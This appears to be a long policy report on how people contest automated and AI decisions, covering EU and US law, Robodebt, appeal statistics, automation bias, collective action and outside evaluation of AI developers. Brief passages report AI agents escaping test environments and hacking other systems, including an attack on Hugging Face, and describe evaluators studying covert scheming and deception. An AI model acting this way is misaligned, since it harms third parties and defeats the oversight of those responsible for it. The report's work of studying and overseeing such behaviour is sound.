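The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. According to *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025), this article is sometimes called the Kafka provision.

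Article 22 has three exceptions: the person consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or the law authorises it. Under the first two exceptions, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. A welfare office normally relies on authorisation by law, and that law must contain suitable safeguards of its own. The cleaner's rights would therefore depend partly on her country's benefits legislation.

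*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) explains that the right to contest covers only decisions made "solely" by a machine. An office might therefore try to avoid it by having an official approve each result. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions.

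The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If it had ruled otherwise, the woman would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score and SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision. By the same reasoning, a welfare office that nearly always follows a fraud score will struggle to argue that its staff decide. The court did not set a threshold, though, so an office whose staff overrule the score in one case in five would have a better argument.

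For decisions like these, the GDPR also requires organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces how the court has interpreted this duty, most recently in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the credit agency had to explain, in terms the customer could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to their data.

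A mathematical formula would not meet this standard, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the customer's result might. If the office told the cleaner that she would have qualified with one earner in her household, she would find the mistake at once. The court also ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Eric Loomis had no such procedure available when he challenged his risk score in Wisconsin.

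These rights could still change. The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package to simplify digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text in which member states appeared to have removed the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*) but still have to negotiate a final text with the European Parliament. The existing article applies until then.

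### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR misses. Under *Article 86* (European Commission), a person can ask an organisation to explain the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This right applies when the organisation bases the decision on the output of a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, and the right applies even if an official made the final decision.

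Article 86 does not give anyone a right to have the decision changed. Article 85 lets anyone complain to the authority that supervises AI products if they think somebody has broken the Act. But the authority uses complaints to help police the market and has no duty to reopen the complainant's case.

Articles 85 and 86 have formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. But in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for the listed uses until 2 December 2027. Those rules include the definition of a high-risk system, the duty to tell people that such a system is helping to decide their case, and the requirement for competent human oversight. An office could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain, and a court may have to settle the point.

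If a system is already on the market when the postponed rules start, the AI Act generally covers it only once its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A claimant assessed by an existing welfare system may therefore have to wait almost four years for a clear right to an explanation under the Act.

An opinion article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the GDPR may limit the practical effect of Article 86. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. But it could matter a good deal for people like the cleaner, because officials often sign welfare decisions, and the GDPR's protection is least certain in those cases.

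### What changed in the US federal memoranda

In 2024 OMB, the office behind the federal AI inventories, told agencies to notify people when AI influenced an important decision against them, to let them opt out in favour of a human decision-maker where practicable, and to offer human review and an appeal. According to Gaikwad and colleagues, the guidance that replaced this in April 2025 kept human oversight and appeals but dropped the notice and opt-out requirements.

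This saved agencies work, but it made the remaining protection less useful. A veteran can still appeal a refused claim, and other laws may entitle them to reasons, but the veteran may never learn that a score contributed to the refusal.

Both memoranda, which a later administration can easily withdraw, impose duties on agencies rather than granting rights to affected people. Gaikwad and colleagues conclude that executives can create protections quickly but these can also disappear quickly, whereas legislation takes longer and lasts. The AI Act partly supports this, since its rights survived the July amendments. But legislators postponed the rules that make those rights usable, so a statutory right can also remain unusable for years.

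### Colorado's new law

In 2024 Colorado passed what supporters called the first comprehensive state law on AI. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which repeals and replaces that law. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that the new law drops many procedural duties, including impact assessments, and applies to "automated decision-making technology" instead of AI. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

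Colorado's law covers most of the six steps. An organisation must give notice before it uses the technology to influence an important decision, although a prominent public posting is enough. If the decision harms someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain in plain language what was decided and what role the technology played. The person can then ask for the system's name and version and the sources of their data, correct factual errors, and request a human review.

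The law defines a meaningful review unusually well. The reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision and training for the job, must consider the available evidence, must understand the main factors behind the output, and must not simply default to it. But the organisation only has to offer a review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Colorado's law may do little for welfare claimants. It lists public benefits among the decisions it covers, but it binds only persons "doing business in Colorado", and it is doubtful whether a government office counts. It also excludes technology used for fraud prevention, and that exclusion could apply to welfare fraud scores. The law lets people correct facts, but not predictions or scores.

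Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and must usually give the organisation 60 days to fix a breach first. The legislature provided $46,190 for this work in the first year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time post. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy campaign group EPIC, criticises the law's many exemptions and the lack of any right for individuals to sue under it. The law leaves existing rights intact, so a person could still sue for discrimination.

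| | GDPR | EU AI Act | Colorado, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | For solely automated decisions | From December 2027 | A public posting is enough |
| Reasons | On request | On request, possibly not before December 2027 | Within 30 days of a harmful decision |
| Correction of data | Yes | No separate right | Facts, but not scores or predictions |
| Human review | For decisions based on consent or a contract; otherwise it depends on the authorising law | No individual right | Where "commercially reasonable" |
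| Who can enforce it | The person, through a regulator or court | Mainly regulators, who accept complaints | The attorney general |

### How Robodebt created false debts

Automated systems can make mistakes on a huge scale even without machine learning. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran nationally from 2016, used little more than division. The welfare agency, Centrelink, compared the fortnightly earnings people had reported while on benefits with the yearly earnings in their tax records. If the two did not match and the person could not explain the difference, the system spread the yearly figure evenly across the year and used the result to calculate a debt.

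Consider someone who earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work and nothing in the other 13, when they claim benefit. They report their income correctly throughout. A year has 26 fortnights, so averaging gives:

A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 per fortnight

The system now treats them as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefit, when they earned nothing. Suppose, to simplify, that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150. The false income would reduce it by 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$425. Over 13 fortnights, the system would calculate an overpayment of 13 × 425 = A$5,525, although the person owed nothing.

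Averaging a person's annual income gives the right fortnightly figure only if they earn about the same amount every fortnight, and many people on benefits have irregular work. Staff had previously checked more of the income mismatches themselves, for instance by asking employers for records. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier.

Robodebt also shows that winning an individual appeal can change little for other people. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government did not appeal, but it kept averaging. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people could not easily find the ruling and use it. A royal commission later found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging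 did not comply with the law.

The practice ended in November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato was unlawful. That was more than three years after the national launch and 32 months after Carney's ruling. In 2021 the judge who approved a class action settlement found that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government repaid the money, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

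In 2023 the royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It had heard evidence from two mothers whose sons killed themselves after Centrelink pursued them for debts, and no refund could undo those deaths.

### How many errors appeals correct

An appeals system can miss most of an agency's errors. In an invented example, an agency makes 100,000 decisions, of which 10,000 are wrong. If 5% of the people who received wrong decisions appeal, and 80% of those 500 appeals succeed, the agency corrects 400 errors and leaves 9,600 uncorrected.

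share of errors corrected = share who appeal × share who win = 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%

If every appeal succeeded, the agency would correct only 100 more errors, whereas it would correct 400 more if the share of people who appeal doubled to 10%. In a system like this, helping people through the first four steps does far more good than improving the hearing. An appeal rate of 5% is plausible, because if half of the people with a good case who reached each of the first four steps got through it, only about 6% would file (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5).

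American health insurance has a similar pattern. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that in 2023 private Medicare plans received appeals against about 12% of their refusals of treatment requests, and about 82% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the 82% figure may not apply to all refusals. The figures also include decisions that people made without AI. But they show that people may appeal few refusals even when most appeals succeed.

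Appeal statistics can also make an agency look more accurate than it is. The agency in the example could announce that reviewers had overturned only 0.4% of its decisions, although 10% were wrong. The 9,600 uncorrected errors would probably fall most heavily on people who were ill, could not read the letter or had nobody to advise them.

### Do human reviewers catch the mistakes?

Laws often rely on human review to make automated decisions safe, but people tend to accept a machine's output, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid and some without. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, while students without it noticed the same events 97% of the time.

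Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%.

Welfare decisions differ from both tasks, but public agencies provide some evidence. From 2014, Poland used software to sort unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the category but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. The software may often have been right, but staff also had little time, and some feared having to justify a change to their superiors.

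The best evidence in favour of reviewers comes from Allegheny County. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), studied a period when a technical fault caused the county's child-welfare tool to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They could see other information about the family and had discretion to disagree with the score, both of which Colorado's definition of a meaningful review requires.

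Human review can work, but that depends on what the reviewer knows and is free to do. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 such policies and argued that they can make a faulty system look legitimate while shifting the blame to front-line staff. Green would require agencies to show that their oversight works before they rely on it. An agency could test its oversight by adding invented cases that contain known errors to reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many they catch. It could also hide the software's output from the appeal reviewer until the reviewer has read the evidence and reached a view.

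### The case for individual appeals

Appeals have advantages that registers, audits and public votes cannot provide. An appeal can get the cleaner her rent money this month, while reforming the software might take years. It also lets her introduce a fact that only she knows. She doesn't need a majority or campaign behind her, which matters to people with unusual circumstances, whose problems a citywide consultation would probably miss.

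An appeal also obliges an agency to defend a particular decision. The government kept Robodebt going through years of public criticism, but conceded that income averaging was unlawful when it had to justify Deanna Amato's debt to a judge. But Amato had lawyers from Victoria Legal Aid, and most people with a similar debt did not.

An agency can detect a problem from even a small number of appeals. If 400 of 500 appeals succeed, it has strong evidence that something is wrong, even though 95% of the people who received wrong decisions never appealed. It can read the 400 rulings, find that many concern relatives who have moved out, and correct the database. The low appeal rate does the most harm when the agency treats each successful appeal as an isolated mistake.

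### Changes that would strengthen appeals

Automatic notice would help with most of the six steps. Each refusal letter could name the system, list the main facts the system used and explain what would have changed the result. The cleaner would then see her brother's wages in the letter without having to request her file. Agencies already hold this information for simple rules, so including it would cost little. An agency that could not produce such a letter for a complicated model would have good reason not to use that model for benefits. The period for appeal should start only when the person has received the explanation.

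Suspending the decision during an appeal would protect people who cannot safely wait for the outcome. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must offer a hearing before they cut off welfare, because a person without money for food or rent can hardly prepare a case. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing, partly because those payments did not depend on financial need.

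Suspension costs money, because an agency will pay some people who later lose and may never recover all of the money. It also doesn't help a new claimant like the cleaner, who has no existing payment to continue. She would need a temporary payment or a very quick decision. Suspension is easier to justify for disputed debts, because the agency can collect later if it turns out to be right.

Correcting the decisions of everyone affected by a proven fault would make the largest difference. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 errors in the invented example come from one outdated database. If one successful appeal led the agency to correct all 6,000, and appeals corrected 4% of the other 4,000, then 6,160 errors would be corrected instead of 400. Australia showed that this is possible when it identified the debts it had based on averaging and refunded people without making them appeal. Errors of individual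 judgement are harder to correct, because somebody has to review each case.

An agency can find the other people harmed by an error only if it knows which version of a system assessed each person. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a dossier on every AI system they use in official decisions, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. Caputo also proposes that courts defer to agencies that audit their AI against set standards. Such deference would reward careful testing, but a system can pass an audit with a low overall error rate and still be wrong about the person appealing, so judges should not let a good audit decide an individual appeal.

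Somebody also has to decide whether an error is part of a wider fault. An agency has a reason to call it a one-off, since admitting a pattern could mean paying thousands of people. Legislators could instead let the appeal tribunal decide. The tribunal would order the agency to search for similar cases, and it would publish its ruling so that other claimants could rely on it.

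## How organised groups, regulators and outside evaluators challenge AI decisions

An individual appeal can correct one refusal, but changing the system that produced it usually takes people acting together and an institution with power over whoever runs the system. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that outsiders need ways to challenge a company's decisions, because consultation alone is not enough to make companies serve the public interest. The paper is about private companies, but most of its reasoning also applies to public agencies.

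### Why consultation is not enough

Cohen and Suzor start from the fact that people disagree about what the public interest requires. A survey can find what most people prefer, but most people may not notice a harm that falls on a minority, such as moderation software that keeps deleting posts in a language few people speak. Discussion can help, though pressure to agree may lead participants to stop voicing objections they still hold. The company usually sets the agenda for both. The people affected also change as customers find new uses for a general-purpose model, so a panel that was representative in March may include nobody from the group harmed in October.

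The power to challenge a company's AI decisions lets people who were left out of them object later, and it gives the company a reason to listen before it decides. Cohen and Suzor say this works only if groups can organise, several bodies share power so that they can check one another (a separation of powers), and outsiders have information that the company does not control.

Organisation, access to information and legal power each depend on the other two. Suppose delivery riders suspect that an app pays less to riders who turn down jobs. Each rider sees only their own payslips, so the riders have to organise to find the pattern. They still need the pay formula to prove it, and the company has no reason to hand that over unless a court or regulator can compel it. The regulator may not know where to look until the riders complain, and if the company is its only source of information, the company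 can mislead it.

Cohen and Suzor take these conditions from democratic theory and do not test them, so the evidence has to come from cases in which people challenged AI and won or lost.

### Bargaining over AI at work

Roughly 11,500 members of the Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days in 2023, and film studios could not replace them all as they could a single screenwriter who objected to AI. Under the agreement that ended the strike, a studio cannot require a writer to use AI. If it gives a writer an AI-generated draft, it must disclose this, and it cannot pay the writer the lower fee that applies to rewriting a human's script. The Guild can take a breach to arbitration, so no writer has to sue an employer alone.

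The agreement does not stop studios from using AI, and it does not settle whether they may train models on writers' scripts. It also binds only the companies that signed it, and most AI developers did not. In December 2024 the Guild complained that studios, which usually own the copyright in scripts, had done nothing about technology companies training models on them. Six months later, Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney, but over their characters rather than scripts.

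Other performers have won similar limits. In late 2023, film and television actors won the right to consent to digital copies of themselves and to be paid for them. Video game performers reached a deal in 2025 after striking for almost a year. Their deal also lets them suspend consent to new uses of their digital copies during a strike.

German workers can influence such decisions without striking. Employees can elect a works council, and their employer needs its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. The need for the council's agreement makes this partnership in Arnstein's terms. Since 2021 the council has also been entitled to an outside expert when it has to assess AI. But in 2024 a Hamburg court refused to let a works council block ChatGPT where staff used their own accounts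 in a web browser, because the employer had not installed the tool and could not see the data.

Unions and works councils gain this power by representing their members, whose interests can differ from the public's. Nobody at the screenwriters' negotiations represented viewers, and a works council may have little reason to fight for applicants the employer's software rejects.

### Lawsuits on behalf of a group

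Dutch authorities used a system called SyRI (System Risk Indication) to link government records, such as those on work, benefits, taxes and debts, and flag people who might be committing fraud. They used it in poorer neighbourhoods. The government kept the risk model secret and did not have to tell people that SyRI had flagged them, so very few individuals could have known they had a case.

Dutch law lets an association or foundation sue to protect other people's interests. A coalition of civil rights groups used this right to challenge SyRI, the government's fraud detection system, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the system too opaque for anyone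 to check whether the intrusion was justified. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

Secrecy had left Eric Loomis unable to check his risk score in Wisconsin, but it helped the claimants here because the Dutch state had to justify its intrusion and could not do so without revealing how the system worked. Their victory was limited, however, because Parliament later passed a broader law on data sharing between public bodies and private partners, which critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

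Group lawsuits are much harder to bring against AI companies. Cohen and Suzor point out that claimants usually need an established legal wrong, a concrete injury and, if they want damages, proof of each person's loss. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court rejected a claim against Google on behalf of about four million iPhone users, partly because there was no such proof for each user. The SyRI coalition avoided this problem because it asked the court to set aside legislation rather than award damages. It could also invoke a human right against the state. Even a well-organised group that objected to a frontier developer's decision to train a dangerous model might have no comparable rule to rely on.

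Lawsuits may also work best alongside other kinds of pressure. Cohen and Suzor attribute the exposure of Australia's Robodebt scheme to a combination of complaints, a social media campaign, press coverage that began with a whistleblower, class actions, and inquiries by the ombudsman, the Senate and a royal commission.

### What regulators and courts can compel

Dividing power among several bodies forces each of them to explain its decisions to the others. Cohen and Suzor want many partly independent bodies to check an AI company, some of them inside it. Their example is a pharmaceutical company whose chief executive must personally approve any decision to overrule the quality control manager.

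Internal checks are fragile when the company can abolish or ignore them. Google dissolved an AI ethics board after employees objected to some of its members. Many members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company failed to consult them on plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools. Cohen and Suzor therefore recommend protecting people in these roles from arbitrary dismissal, for instance by making their posts a legal requirement.

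A company cannot abolish a regulator. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. If a company refuses such demands, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce them.

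The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but it has no general power to license AI models or to stop one because it is dangerous. A deception case needs a misleading claim, so the FTC has less to enforce when a developer promises less. Anthropic may have removed a possible basis for such a case when it dropped its implied promise to pause development. The separation of powers is also incomplete, because the FTC's chairman sits on the president's AI task force, and the White House negotiated the companies' voluntary accord.

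The European Commission can intervene more directly. Since August 2026 the AI Act has let it demand information, test a general-purpose model, restrict the model's sale in the EU and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission can use its powers only after developers have made some of the riskiest decisions.

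The EU AI Act gives outsiders some formal ways to prompt an investigation. Businesses that build on a model can file a complaint about its developer, and a panel of independent scientists can send the Commission an alert. Ordinary users and campaign groups can write to the Commission, but the Act gives them no equivalent formal role.

Courts can compel disclosure too. In a copyright case brought by news organisations, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The claimants' lawyers could examine them in confidence, which helped their case but gave the public little information.

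### What companies report about themselves

The company itself is the easiest source of information. Cohen and Suzor accept that outsiders will always depend on it to some extent, as aviation regulators depend on airlines to report incidents. But a company that chooses what to measure and how to present it can direct attention away from a problem.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has compared Anthropic's Risk Reports with unpublished evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automated research. It agreed with the conclusion, partly on the basis of other evidence, but found that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had drawn on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a negative one.

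The public version of the August report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

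The public statement was defensible, but it would have left readers more reassured than the private report justified. Only someone who had seen both could have known this.

### Paid auditors

An outside evaluator has a reason to keep the company that hires it happy. Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as one of its evaluators in September 2026. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic will pay Accenture for the evaluation, although *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

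Accenture also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to business customers. Its knowledge of how firms use Claude could make it a better evaluator, but it could lose business if its findings deter those customers. Cohen and Suzor suggest limiting such conflicts by separating audits from other services, changing auditors periodically and publishing their reports.

### Evaluators inside the companies

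Outside evaluators have usually tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses problems that arise earlier. It cites an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research says that tests of the finished model could not have caught this, and that outside evaluators need access like an employee's.

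METR now has much stronger rights at Anthropic than it had during its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it said that those tests were not audits and did not provide meaningful oversight, because confidentiality agreements gave it no right to disclose its findings outside the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access to its internal tools, company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto.

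In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo Research is examining whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Transluce is checking the quality of the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception, and Goodfire is studying what happens inside the models.

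| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff |
| Who sets the scope? | METR, within the access Anthropic grants | OpenAI and each assessor agree on it; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more access |
| Who can redact? | Anthropic | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
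| Who can delay? | Publication waits for Anthropic's redaction review | OpenAI wants time to fix problems before publication |
| What can they say about the limits? | Whether redactions significantly affected the findings | Apollo and Transluce can explain how restrictions affected their conclusions |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) freely gave its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which is more honest than silent deletion, but readers still have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

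OpenAI's assessors have narrower access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project and says Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although dangers may appear first in those models. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a term that lets Apollo publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI cannot demand that Apollo redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

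Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance.

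Despite its short stay, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's Foundation, and it can raise disputes with the committee directly. This access is valuable because the committee can halt a release. Goodfire, at the other extreme, is working mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work.

### Whistleblowers and the new state laws

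Whistleblowers do not need a company's permission, so they can reveal things it would never show an evaluator. But they may lose their careers, and one person often sees only part of the evidence. Companies have also used money to keep staff silent. Until press reports in May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

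California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from punishing their safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports, publish a safety framework and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The special protection does not cover contractors, or engineers in other departments who come across the same danger.

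New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers, a payments news site, it will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to have safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Employees in New York have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers dangers to public health and safety.

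Neither state requires independent audits. Illinois will be the first state to require them, with annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Illinois's general whistleblower law also protects people who report a serious public danger.

These laws make some voluntary disclosures mandatory, so companies cannot drop them when they become inconvenient. In California and New York, however, only the attorney general can enforce the safety duties, so a member of the public who spots a breach can only report it. The value of audits will also depend on what auditors examine. Pielemeier and colleagues report that Google wants established firms to begin by checking whether a company followed its own process. A company with a poor process could get a perfect score in such an audit. Anthropic suggests assigning assessors at random, which would stop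 a developer from choosing a lenient one. Meta's policy statement does not mention external audits.

### Do expert evaluators stand in for the public?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, so it shows outside evaluators the evidence and lets them report what they conclude.

There is a strong case for this arrangement. Publication could help attackers, and releasing details of faster training methods could also speed up the race that worries safety researchers. Expert evaluators can also find errors that the public might not. METR's staff noticed the miscounted survey answer because they knew what to look for and had the time, whereas people at a public meeting would probably have missed it.

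However, evaluators do not represent anyone. People affected by Claude cannot remove METR the way union members can vote out a leader who accepts a bad deal. METR says it relies on donations and that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. The companies therefore do not pay it directly for a verdict, but METR still needs their cooperation to do its work.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not meaningfully independent. Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. These ties have not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic's reports. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, which is harder to answer. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks,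 but bank supervisors act for a government that can order a bank to change what it does.

Evaluators and the public may also want answers to different questions. OpenAI's four assessors are studying whether its models misbehave and whether its safeguards work. None is assigned to study whether a product will put people out of work or whether teenagers should use it.

Evaluators are more useful as a source of information for people who represent a constituency. NPR reports that METR's November findings led some people in the field to call for new regulation of AI that builds more powerful AI. Legislators could strengthen this role by requiring companies to give a regulator the full report and letting the regulator decide disputes over redaction. The EU's Court of Justice requires a similar procedure when a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret. Legislators could also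 fund evaluators through a levy on developers, assign them at random, and let unions, patients' groups and consumer organisations propose some of the questions.

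## Citizens' assemblies on AI

Citizens' assemblies offer the public representation that outside evaluators lack, though evaluators can examine a model more closely. A lottery picks a group of ordinary people who roughly mirror a population, and the group hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* cites an international database of 733 such exercises between 1986 and October 2023. Assemblies have considered subjects from abortion law to city planning, but few have dealt with AI.

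### How an assembly works

Practice varies, but most assemblies follow the steps below. A sponsor can steer the result at nearly every one.

1. Question: a government, parliament or charity convenes the assembly, usually hires an outside organiser, and sets the question. A sponsor that asks "How should we use AI?" has already ruled out not using it.
2. First lottery: the organiser sends invitations to thousands of random addresses. People without a fixed address are missing from most address lists.
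3. Second lottery: software draws the members from those who volunteer, so that the group matches the population on characteristics such as age, sex and district. The organiser decides which characteristics count.
4. Payment: members receive a fee and sometimes childcare. A low fee discourages people who would lose wages by attending.
5. Evidence: speakers brief the members and answer their questions. Whoever picks the speakers can leave out a point of view.
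6. Deliberation: members talk in small groups with facilitators, who can steer the discussion by deciding what is off the subject.
7. Vote: members vote on the proposals they have drafted. A high threshold favours proposals that hardly anyone minds.
8. Response: the sponsor replies. It may adopt only what it already wanted to do, or nothing.

The second lottery is necessary because some kinds of people volunteer more than others. Suppose 400 people in a county reply, 300 of them over 45 and 100 younger, although half the county's adults are in each group. To fill 40 places, the organiser draws 20 people from each group, so a younger volunteer has a 1 in 5 chance of a place and an older one has a 1 in 15 chance. This corrects the age balance but not differences that nobody measured. If people who dislike AI are more likely to volunteer, the assembly will contain too many of them in both age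 groups.

### Snohomish County, Washington

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, has more than 870,000 people and is the largest place in the United States to have held a citizens' assembly. *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026), an editorial in the local newspaper, The Herald, reports that the county council voted 3–1 for the assembly in July 2025. Councillors Nate Nehring, a Republican, and Jared Mead, a Democrat, suggested AI as the subject. Civic Genius, a programme of the non-profit National Civic League, ran the assembly with money from five foundations.

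According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, Civic Genius posted 15,000 letters to random addresses and then drew a representative group of 40 residents by lottery. Greene Barrett's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* adds that Civic Genius hand-delivered about 250 more invitations to social service organisations and care providers, to reach people who might not have a permanent address. On the first day 32 people came, and 29 finished, although some descriptions, such as New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, give 40 as the number who deliberated. Losing more than a quarter of the original 40 may have made the group less representative. Members received childcare and $500 for about 40 hours. That is about $12.50 an hour, which is below Washington's minimum wage.

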